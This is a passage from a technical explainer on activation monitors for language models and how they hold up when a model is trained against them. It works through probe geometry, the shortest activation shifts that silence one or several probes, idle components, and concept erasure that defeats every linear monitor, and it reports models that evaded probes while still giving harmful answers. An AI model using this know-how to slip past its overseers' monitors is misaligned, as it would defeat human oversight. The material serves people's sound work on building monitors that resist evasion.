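# Single-direction and subspace monitors when a model is trained against them

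## What activation monitors are and what it means to train against them

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text and flags a property such as deception, harmfulness or toxicity. Other monitors use only what the model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning many models write before they answer. That written record is becoming less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to work on monitors that inspect the model's internals. Such monitors also need little extra computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026)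 describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A developer can put monitorability at risk by training a model until a deception monitor stops firing. The model may then deceive less, or it may deceive as much as before but with internal numbers that no longer trigger the monitor.

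### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then processes these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this processing as a running sum, called the residual stream. At each token position, the sum starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. Parts of the layers also copy information from one token's sum to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

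An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to this vector stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a monitor at a middle layer can detect what much earlier layers wrote. They also note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. Researchers therefore usually look for a concept along a direction, which is a unit vector in activation space, rather than in a single coordinate. An activation's component along a direction is a weighted sum of its coordinates.

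### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes in a typical way. They gave toxic internet comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, let it write replies of up to 64 tokens, and recorded the activations at all 34 layers. They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens to get one vector per layer, and used a separate text classifier to label each reply toxic or not. They then fitted a probe at each layer on 500 replies and kept the one at layer 20, which best separated toxic from non-toxic replies.

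Averaging is only one way to combine many tokens into one score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares it with other methods, including an attention probe, which learns one vector for scoring tokens and a second for weighting them.

Wehner and Fritz used logistic regression. The probe computes a score z = w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A fixed S-shaped function then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum. If a linear probe fails, the cause is therefore the activations or the labelled data,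 not an unlucky fitting run.

The other common method needs no search. It sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why the two methods can disagree. In a made-up example with two coordinates, suppose deceptive text contributes (1, 0) to an activation and honest text contributes (−1, 0), while the text's formality, which is unrelated to deception, contributes (f, f) with f between −3 and 3. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference-of-means probe scores only that coordinate. Because f also affects that coordinate, a very formal honest text (−1 + 3 = 2) outscores a neutral deceptive one (1). The weights (1, −1) cancel formality and always give 1 for deceptive text and −1 for honest text. Logistic regression moves toward these weights, which are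 45 degrees away from the direction in which deception changes the activation.

Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means to bring it close to the same answer. They multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each class. In their experiments on simple true and false statements, the two methods classified about equally well, but editing activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's output. The best direction for detecting a property can therefore differ from the direction through which the property affects the output, even when both give similar accuracy.

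### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, the developer can intervene when a score exceeds the threshold, rather than let the model continue. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of positive examples it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but cannot reduce either.

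AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested a logistic-regression probe on records of AI agents that sometimes made false claims to users about what they had done. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false positive rates are per turn, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate would flag roughly 15% of honest runs of that length.

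### One direction or several

A single-direction monitor computes its score as one weighted sum of activation coordinates plus a constant, however the weights were chosen. An ensemble combines the outputs of several monitors by averaging, voting, or flagging when any one fires. A subspace monitor bases its decision on several directions in a way that no single weighted sum can reproduce. A polytope monitor, for example, is a set of probes that flags an activation when any one of them fires, so the unflagged region is bounded by several flat faces. A multi-layer monitor reads activations from more than one layer. For instance, the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses the concatenated activations of every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

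These kinds of monitor overlap, and the number of probes doesn't always show which kind a monitor is. Averaging the raw scores of ten linear probes at one layer gives a single weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the ensemble is a single-direction monitor. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses a single direction, but over a much longer vector.

### Training against a monitor

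Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. To keep the measurement from influencing the model, they prevented a probe's errors from changing the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside its layers). Training against a monitor deliberately lets the monitor's output change those weights.

Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and then the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Wehner and Fritz added a term to the loss:

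total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × (probe's estimated probability of toxicity)

λ sets the weight of the probe penalty in the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) for each probe at each token, where z is the probe's score, so the penalty is zero when z is −1 or below. Gradient pressure is the push that such an objective exerts on the model's weights. The monitor may be frozen, with its weights fixed throughout training, or refitted, with its weights updated as the model's activations change.

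Neither penalty measures behaviour. Each falls whenever the activations move in the right direction, and different changes to the weights can cause this. In the two-coordinate example, the probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. If training adds 2 to the second coordinate of every activation, the score of every deceptive text drops from 1 to −1 and the monitor stops flagging them, even though the first coordinate, which encodes deception, has not changed. Honest texts also drop, from −1 to −3, so a newly fitted probe separates the classes perfectly. The old probe does too if its threshold is moved, because its AUROC is still 1 even though its recall at the original threshold is 0. A study that reports only the AUROC can therefore make the monitor look intact, while one that reports only the recall can make it look useless.

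Training against a monitor can end in three ways, all of which lower the monitor's score. The behaviour may change, it may persist in a form that a newly fitted linear probe still detects, or it may persist in a form that no linear probe detects. The second and third outcomes are both evasion, but fitting a new probe restores the monitor only in the second.

| What happened | Score of the monitor in the objective | Behaviour, judged without the monitor | AUROC of a newly fitted linear probe |
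|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | Falls | Improves | High or low |
| Behaviour stayed, still linearly detectable | Falls | Persists | High |
| Behaviour stayed, not linearly detectable | Falls | Persists | Near 0.5 |

The behavioural column requires a test that doesn't use activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses StrongREJECT, which grades how fully answers to harmful requests provide the harmful content, and MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The need for such a test is the main weakness in applying any of the results to practice. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity partly because a text classifier can recognise it, but the case for activation monitors rests on misbehaviour that is hard to see in the output. There may be no behavioural test for well-hidden deception, which would leave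 the column blank.

For the last column, Wehner and Fritz measure the AUROC of three sets of probes: those in the training objective, held-out probes fitted beforehand on other data, and probes fitted from scratch after training. If only the first set gets worse, the model has learned to evade those particular probes. If the held-out probes also fail but the new ones work, the model now represents the information in a way the old probes don't detect. If the new probes fail too, the information may no longer be linearly readable, at least at the layers and with the number of examples that Wehner and Fritz tried.

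The choice of text for the new probes also matters. Wehner and Fritz collect activations while the model writes its own replies. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group fits its new probes on a fixed set of labelled prompts and completions, which tests whether the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text in general. This is a slightly different question from whether a probe would detect harmful behavior by the model itself.

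A drop in AUROC also needs to be compared with the drop that fine-tuning causes without a probe in the training. When Wehner and Fritz reduced toxicity with only a text classifier to guide training, the AUROC of newly fitted probes still fell to 0.770. They ran each condition once, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result shows that fine-tuning can lower a probe's AUROC even when no probe is used in training.

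### Pressure on weights and pressure through inputs

Users can also try to evade a monitor by rewording a request for forbidden help until the monitor no longer flags it. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the user can reach only those activations that the existing layers produce from some piece of text. Training alters the layers themselves, which removes this limit and lets it shift the activations for every input at once. The user's task is easier in another respect, because one working prompt is enough, whereas training has to lower the monitor's score across a whole dataset, usually with another term in the loss that preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

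Evidence about attacks on a monitor therefore may not carry over to training against it, or the reverse. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved probes handled very long prompts but did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested the probes on an unchanged Gemini model, so the result doesn't show how the probes would perform if they were part of a training objective. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group tried two known attacks on its probe-trained models and got encouraging results, but it cautions that neither attack was adapted to the probes, so the tests cannot establish security.

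Economists understand the manipulation of a predictor's inputs well. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a predictor that is trained on clean data and then applied to people who alter their own data, at a known cost, to change its output. Their remedy is to choose the predictor's coefficients in anticipation of that manipulation. It is not obvious what the corresponding cost would be when gradient descent is changing the model that produces the data.

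Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A frozen probe in a training objective is an example, and in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments the models did evade such probes while still giving harmful answers. We can't infer from the law how much a better measure would help. A monitor with more directions blocks some of the ways activations can shift without the behaviour changing. Blocking them could make a real change in behaviour more likely, or it could only delay evasion.

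## How far activations must move to silence one direction or several

A monitor made of many parts may still depend on a single direction. This is true of an average of linear probes' raw scores and of a linear probe on concatenated layers. Changing the activation at right angles to that direction can change every averaged probe's score without changing the average. For example, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½). Adding 3 to the first coordinate and subtracting 3 from the second raises the first probe's score by 3 and lowers the second's by 3, so their average stays the same.

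A linear probe fitted inside a subspace is still a single-direction monitor. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) computed the principal components of layer 15 activations from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted logistic regression on the activations' components along a chosen few of these directions. Each component is a weighted sum of activation coordinates, so a weighted sum of components is too, which is why they describe their pipeline as "fully linear". The choice of subspace affects which direction the probe uses. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading. With about 15 components, picked by a search that used labelled examples of those reports, the AUROC was 0.929.

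Other ways of combining probes do keep several directions. A polytope monitor uses the highest of its probes' scores, and the maximum of several different weighted sums can't be written as a single weighted sum. Majority voting also keeps several directions. Averaging the probes' probabilities instead of their raw scores does too, because each score passes through a nonlinear sigmoid function before the averaging.

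A monitor can also measure how far an activation lies from typical benign activations within a subspace. That distance grows whichever way the activation moves away, whereas a weighted sum that rises in one direction must fall in the opposite one. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) defines a related monitor shaped like a cone, which flags points within some angle of an axis. At 90 degrees the cone becomes a flat half-space and its score becomes an ordinary weighted sum. When Uehara and colleagues trained the axis and the angle together, the angle grew to 90 degrees, so a monitor designed with a curved boundary can end up with a flat one after fitting. They prevented this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both.

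The remaining probes are non-linear. Those in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant vector, replace negative entries with zero, and then take a weighted sum. As long as the same entries stay positive, the score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The weights change when a different set of entries becomes positive, so the direction that lowers the score fastest depends on where the activation is.

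### The shortest silencing shift

Suppose a probe flags an activation h when its score s = w · h + b is above zero. Shifting the activation by δ changes the score by w · δ. Movement at right angles to w has no effect, so the shortest shift that brings the score to zero goes straight against w:

δ = −(s / |w|²) w, with length s / |w|

The shortest shift in activations that lowers a linear monitor's score by s has length s/|w|, where |w| is the length of the monitor's weight vector. If w = (1, −1) and s = 1, that shift is (−½, ½), with length 0.71. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this result as a lemma about the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary.

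Doubling w and b doubles every score s but doesn't change an activation's distance to the boundary, s / |w|. A high raw score therefore doesn't show that an activation is far from the boundary, and comparing two probes requires dividing each score by the length of that probe's weight vector. A training penalty can also push activations past the boundary. If the penalty reaches zero only at s = −1, an activation has to move a distance of (s + 1) / |w| to bring it to zero.

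### Several probes that flag when any one fires

Suppose K probes have weight vectors u₁, …, u_K of length 1, so that each score is also a distance. An activation scores m on each probe, and every pair of weight vectors has the same cosine r, between 0 and 1. The probes are perpendicular when r = 0 and identical when r = 1. A shift in the activation silences the monitor only if it lowers all K scores by at least m.

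Let ū be the average of the K weight vectors. Its squared length is the average of the K² dot products between them, of which K equal 1 and the rest equal r:

|ū|² = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Each probe's weight vector has this same dot product with ū. A shift of length t against ū therefore lowers every score by t|ū|, and all of them reach zero when t = m / |ū|. No shorter shift works. Lowering every score by m also lowers their average by m, and the average is a weighted sum with weights ū, so the single-probe formula already requires a length of m / |ū|. This gives

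shortest silencing shift = m √( K / (1 + (K − 1)r) )

This is elementary geometry about an idealised set of probes. It shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of adding more, with all lengths below in multiples of m:

| Number of probes | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
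| 16 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| Ceiling as K grows | None | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

The distance activations must move is at most m / √r. At r = 0.25, sixteen probes reach 92% of this limit, so more probes with the same correlation can add at most the remaining 8%.

Fitted probes can be much more alike than that. Uehara and colleagues trained polytope monitors for 14 categories of harm and counted two planes as duplicates when the cosine between them exceeded 0.95. For categories such as discrimination and violence, a typical unsafe example violated more planes as planes were added, but accuracy stayed flat because the new planes pointed in directions already covered. At r = 0.95 the ceiling is 1.03m, so any number of such near-duplicates would lengthen the silencing shift by less than 3%. These planes lie in a space of learned features, so the formula applies to shifts of those features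 and only indirectly to shifts of the activation. The overlap between separately trained monitors has to be measured.

It also follows from the derivation that a single probe, with weights ū and the average of the K probes' constants, scores m on this activation and takes the same shift of m / |ū| to silence. For sixteen perpendicular probes that shift is 4m, so the single direction does exactly as well as the sixteen when the shift is measured by plain distance.

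This equality depends on all the probes firing equally. Suppose instead that an activation scores m on one of sixteen perpendicular probes and sits at the threshold of the other fifteen. Silencing the polytope takes a shift of length m. The average probe scores m/16 and its weight vector has length ¼, so a shift of m/4 silences it. Silencing the probe that fired would take a shift of m even if it were the only probe, but alone it would miss the harmful activations that fire the others.

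Both cases reflect a general fact about convex regions, that the distance from an outside point to the region equals the distance to the farthest flat boundary separating them. For any one activation, silencing some single linear probe therefore takes exactly as large a shift as silencing every probe in the polytope. That probe may differ between activations, but a single-direction monitor must use the same one for all of them. Extra probes lengthen the shift when different harmful examples fire different probes, but not when every harmful example fires all of them equally, so we can't tell from the number of probes alone whether the extra ones help.

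There is some evidence that polytopes do spread harmful examples across their faces. Chen, As and Krause (2025) brought this kind of monitor to language models in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They trained theirs only on labels for whether a text was safe, but individual faces still came to specialise in different kinds of harm. The fitting procedure in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* encourages the same specialisation by requiring benign tokens to satisfy every probe but assigning each harmful token to just one probe that must detect it. However, the duplicates that Uehara and colleagues found show that a larger polytope is not necessarily more varied.

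### When movement costs performance

Euclidean distance counts a step of a given length the same in every direction, but researchers have also used other measures. To correct a model's answer while it is writing, Chen and colleagues look for the smallest move that brings an unsafe activation inside all the faces of their polytope. They measure the move by summing the absolute changes in the coordinates. For a single linear probe, this measure would favour changing only the coordinate with the largest weight. One could rotate the coordinates without affecting the model, so it is hard to see why that coordinate should be special.

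In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the measure of how far activations move should reflect what the model does with them. They study steering, which means editing activations to change a model's output. Their aim is to bring a probe's score to a chosen value while changing everything else as little as possible. If change is measured by Euclidean distance, the solution is a step along w. When they took such steps in Gemma-3-4B to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains", some probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Minimising the change in the output distribution instead moved probability more directly from one verb form to the other.

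A penalty matrix C makes this idea easy to calculate with. Shifting an activation by δ incurs a penalty of δᵀCδ. In the simplest case, C has a separate weight cᵢ for each coordinate, and the total penalty is the sum of cᵢδᵢ². A component of the activation is idle if later layers barely use it, so that moving it incurs little penalty, and needed if moving it noticeably changes the model's output.

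*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a matrix of this kind for activations just before the step that turns them into token probabilities. The derivation starts from the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small shifts, the divergence is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Two shifts of equal length can therefore change the probabilities by very different amounts. A shift that raises every token's score equally doesn't change them, because they depend only on differences between scores.

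The cheapest way to silence one probe follows from the plain-distance result. Stretch each coordinate by √cᵢ, so that cost becomes ordinary squared length. The probe's weights then become wᵢ/√cᵢ, and the single-probe formula gives

lowest cost of silencing one probe = s² / (wᵀC⁻¹w)

When all costs are 1, this is the square of the plain distance s / |w|. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for steering, multiplied by one half because it defines cost as half the quadratic form.

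When moving each component carries its own penalty cᵢ, the denominator is the sum of wᵢ²/cᵢ. A single component with a reasonable weight and a very low penalty can dominate this sum, so the whole probe can be silenced at a low total penalty even if it also uses many needed components. Moving any one component i with non-zero weight is enough to silence the probe, so the minimum total penalty is at most s²cᵢ/wᵢ² for every such component.

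### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose benign activations sit at (0, 0) and flagged ones at (2, 2). Coordinate 1 is unused and has a penalty of 1, while coordinate 2 is needed and has a penalty of 100. Silencing a probe here means lowering its score to the benign level, which is zero.

The first case is a single probe along (1, 1)/√2, the direction that a difference of means would give. The flagged activation (2, 2) scores 2.83, so s² = 8. The denominator is ½ × (1 + 1/100) = 0.505, and the penalty is 8 / 0.505, or about 15.8. The shift with the smallest penalty moves the activation to (−1.96, 1.96), which brings the probe's score to zero. Nearly all the movement is in the first coordinate, which is idle. The second coordinate, which is needed, keeps 98% of its value, so later layers receive almost the same information as before.

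If the monitor instead uses two probes, one for each coordinate, and flags when either fires, both coordinates have to return to zero. The shift with the smallest penalty is then (−2, −2). Its penalty is 4 × 1 + 4 × 100 = 404, about 25 times as large as before.

The table repeats the calculation with other costs and with a single probe on each coordinate.

| Monitor | Both coordinates idle | Only coordinate 2 needed | Both coordinates needed |
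|---|---|---|---|
| One probe along (1, 1)/√2 | 8 | 15.8 | 800 |
| Two probes, one per coordinate | 8 | 404 | 800 |
| One probe on coordinate 1 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| One probe on coordinate 2 | 4 | 400 | 400 |

The second probe adds nothing when changing either coordinate harms performance equally, whether a little or a lot. It helps in the middle column because the model can no longer offset a high value in the needed coordinate with a low value in the idle one, which would do little harm to performance. Extra directions therefore help when they cover components that are needed for the task and that training against a single probe would leave unchanged.

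A single well-aimed probe can be as hard to silence as a pair of probes, one on each coordinate. Silencing a probe on coordinate 2 alone has a cost of 400, and silencing one with weights (1, 100) has a cost of exactly 404, the same as for the pair. But to choose those weights, a developer would have to know which coordinate the model needs. The labels don't contain that information, because in this example the two coordinates separate flagged from benign activations equally well. Using one probe for each coordinate doesn't require that knowledge.

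Adding a perpendicular probe does not necessarily make a monitor much harder to silence. Suppose an activation scores m on each of two probes, along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. By plain distance, adding the second probe doubles the squared length of the silencing shift, from m² to 2m². If squared movement instead carries a penalty of 1 in the first coordinate, which is idle, and 100 in the second, adding the probe raises the total penalty only from 1.98m² to 2m², because lowering the idle coordinate lowers both scores. The formula for K probes still holds with a matrix C of these penalties, but the cosine between the two weight vectors has to be computed with C⁻¹, which gives 0.98 for this pair. Choosing probes for their low cosine in plain activation space could therefore produce an ensemble that looks varied but that a change in one idle component can silence.

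A new probe on coordinate 2 would still easily distinguish the silenced activation at (−1.96, 1.96) from a benign one. Hiding it from every linear probe would require linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor beats a constant guess. That takes a different and larger change than silencing one monitor.

### Idle components in language models

A component can be informative without affecting the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy linear network with three coordinates, which writes its input along (1, 0, 1) and computes its output using the weights (0, 2, 1). Coordinate 1 carries the input perfectly but has no effect on the output. A probe fitted to detect the input by difference of means would have weights proportional to (1, 0, 1), so shifting coordinate 1 alone can silence it without changing the output. The paper also cites Konrad and colleagues, who found that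 a linear probe on a pretrained language model could detect the moral framing of a question, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

Removing a direction from a model's activations tests more directly whether the model uses it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does this with directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. In one small model, the direction had a probe score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing. Removing a direction with a score of 0.710 in another model also changed nothing, while removing one with a score of 0.778 in a third reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. More accurate probes may tend to use components that have more effect on the model's behavior, but three models are too few to establish that, and the paper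 does not draw a general threshold from them.

The great majority of directions appear to be idle. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the outputs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters respond to small shifts in different directions. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the activation space's dimensions. Wang and colleagues obtained 2 to 17% for GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and about 0.1% for two models with 8 billion parameters. The 0.1% figure comes from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, so it measures concentration only within those 50.

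If moving activations changes the output much in so few directions, an ordinary probe probably gives weight to many directions that have little effect. Shafran and Geva found that moving activations along linear probes affected the output only 38% more than moving them in random directions. For differences of means, the effect was 90% larger than for random directions, in line with Marks and Tegmark's finding that edits along such directions have more effect. A difference-of-means monitor isn't necessarily harder to silence, though, because these measurements cover only movement straight along the weight vector. The silencing shift that affects the output least instead uses components that have some weight in the monitor but little effect on the output. To prevent this, a developer has to remove the monitor's weight from those components.

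Shafran and Geva estimated the directions to which the output is most sensitive, kept up to 128 of them, and required the weights of their causal probes to lie within that subspace. With 128 directions, median detection accuracy was 90.4%, about three percentage points below the 93.8% for unrestricted probes. Shifting activations at right angles to the subspace doesn't change such a probe's score, so a model can't silence the monitor using idle components outside the subspace. The two-coordinate example suggests that this kind of single-direction monitor should be hard to evade. But Shafran and Geva designed the probes for steering, tested them on concepts such as trust and geographic locations, and did not train a model against them.

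They also found that the directions that affect the output vary with the text the model is processing, which is a problem for any fixed direction. For most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A component that affects the output in one conversation may therefore have no effect in the next. This is a better argument for several probes than the worked example, because no single choice of weights would then work well in every context.

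### How much the cost matrix can tell us

The quadratic formula approximates how much small shifts change the output, but silencing a monitor may take a large shift. Entesari and colleagues point out that for larger shifts the true change may be larger or smaller than the formula gives. Wang and colleagues tested the approximation in a synthetic model where they could compute the exact answer. Their typical steps were between 82 and 1,183 times longer than the distance within which their theory guarantees an accurate estimate of the change. The formula still found almost exactly the right direction, with a median cosine of at least 0.997 to the true optimum, though this may not hold in other models.

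Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found a more systematic departure from a quadratic cost. They shifted activations at an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the last layer. Small shifts had little effect, as if later layers corrected them. The models also tolerated larger shifts along a mixture of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, than along either one alone. If the cost were quadratic, the exponent in their equation for combining the two directions would be 2, but they measured about 2.3.

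Silencing an ensemble of probes requires such a mixed shift. Suppose sixteen perpendicular probes each followed a meaningful direction, and the exponent of 2.3 held for sixteen directions as it did for pairs. The shift of length 4m would then disturb the model only as much as a shift of 3.3m along one of those directions, so the ensemble's advantage over a single probe would shrink but not disappear.

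The 25-fold gap in the worked example also depends on costs chosen to illustrate the point. Wang and colleagues found much smaller gaps when they compared steering with their cost matrix to steering that treated all directions as equally costly, with both methods changing the target concept by the same amount. Ignoring the costs increased the unwanted change in the output by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The gap could probably be larger against a monitor. Wang and colleagues defined their concepts, all verb endings, at the final layer and traced them back to earlier ones, so their directions give no weight to components that never reach the final layer. A probe fitted directly on a middle layer can give weight to those components.

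### From one activation to a whole model

All these formulas assume that a single activation can move freely and make the smallest shift needed. Training can only change weights, and the non-linear layers that use those weights determine which shifts are possible. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group, for example, trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's existing layers, and the same adapter has to lower the probes' scores on every token of every answer. The smallest shift for one activation may be impossible, or may cause unwanted shifts in others. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the smallest achievable shift.

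A polytope can be harder to evade when training has to move many examples together. Suppose there are sixteen groups of harmful examples, and each group scores m on a different one of the sixteen perpendicular probes and sits at the threshold of the rest. If training could choose a separate shift for each group, each shift would need a length of only m. A single shift applied to every group would need a length of 4m, because it would have to lower all sixteen scores. To silence the average probe, a common shift of length m/4 would be enough. A real network falls between separate shifts and one common shift, because its layers can respond differently to different inputs but use the same weights for all of them.

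The penalty for shifting activations also depends on which outputs the training objective protects. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group's objective includes a KL term that penalises changes to the model's answers, but only on benign exchanges. Training can therefore move a component that only harmful answers use with little penalty, but this would alter those answers, which is what the developer wants. The dangerous components are those that no answer uses, because moving them lowers the monitor's score without changing the behaviour. To make evasion harder, a monitor should cover components that the harmful behaviour needs. The sensitivity of the model's output on ordinary text may be a poor guide to which components those are.

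The cost matrix applies to only one version of the model, because training can change the layers after the monitor as well as those before it. If a later layer learns to get the same information from a different component, the component that the monitor covers is no longer used, and the cost of 404 in the worked example falls towards 8. Measurements on an unchanged model can't show how quickly this would happen.

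## When concept erasure hides a concept from every linear monitor

After training has made a monitor stop working, a developer can sometimes restore detection by fitting a new one on the changed activations, as in the two-coordinate example. Concept erasure prevents this for a whole class of classifiers by editing activations so that no classifier in the class, even a newly fitted one, can predict a concept from them. Researchers developed it mainly to remove gender from word vectors and text classifiers, but its central theorem also gives the exact condition under which linear monitors at a layer stop working.

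### Equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations linearly guard a concept if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Activations linearly guard a concept when, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex, like the one logistic regression minimises, when the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses.

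If honest and deceptive texts have the same mean activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on the honest texts is at least the loss at their average score, by Jensen's inequality. For example, two honest texts that score −1 and 3 have logistic losses of 0.31 and 3.05, or 1.68 on average, while a text at their average score of 1 has a loss of only 1.31. The same holds for the deceptive texts. Because the probe is linear, the average score of each class is the score of its mean activation, so equal means give both classes the same average score. Assigning that score to every text would therefore produce a loss no higher than the probe's.

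Conversely, if the class means differ at all, some logistic regression probe beats the constant guess. With all weights at zero, the probe outputs the same probability for every text, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to the difference between the class means. A small step along that difference therefore lowers the loss.

The theorem also determines how far the activations have to move. In the same example, silencing one probe incurred a penalty of only 15.8. Equalising the means by moving only the flagged activations requires an average shift of (−2, −2), with an average penalty of at least 404. Silencing the pair of probes also incurs a penalty of 404, so two well-placed probes are as hard to silence in this example as all possible linear probes together.

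### The smallest edit

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that Belrose and colleagues derived from the theorem. It replaces an activation h with

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the activations. The matrix W whitens them, which means that it rescales and mixes the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies in directions correlated with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, which puts this part back into the original units, and the formula subtracts it from h.

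The directions that P keeps come from the cross-covariance matrix, which records how each activation coordinate varies with membership of each class. For a two-class concept, as Marks and Tegmark point out, its two columns are the mean difference d and the same vector with its sign reversed. The matrix therefore has rank one, and P keeps a single direction. In that case the formula simplifies to

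r(h) = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The weights w are those of the covariance-corrected difference-of-means probe. LEACE uses this probe to measure how strongly an activation shows the concept, and then moves the activation along d by the corresponding amount.

Removing one direction is therefore enough to defeat every linear probe at that layer. A concept with more classes requires removing more directions, but always fewer than the number of classes. For example, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations to erase 18 part-of-speech tags.

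Belrose and colleagues also proved that no other edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant can equalise the means with a smaller mean squared movement. This remains true if a penalty matrix C weights movement in some directions more heavily than in others. The edit can leave most other information intact. When they erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, but accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

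### Why iterative nullspace projection needs many rounds

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes many steps. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) fit a linear classifier, remove every activation's component along the classifier's weight vector, fit another classifier on what remains, and repeat. They applied INLP to GloVe word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, using the words most strongly associated with men and with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

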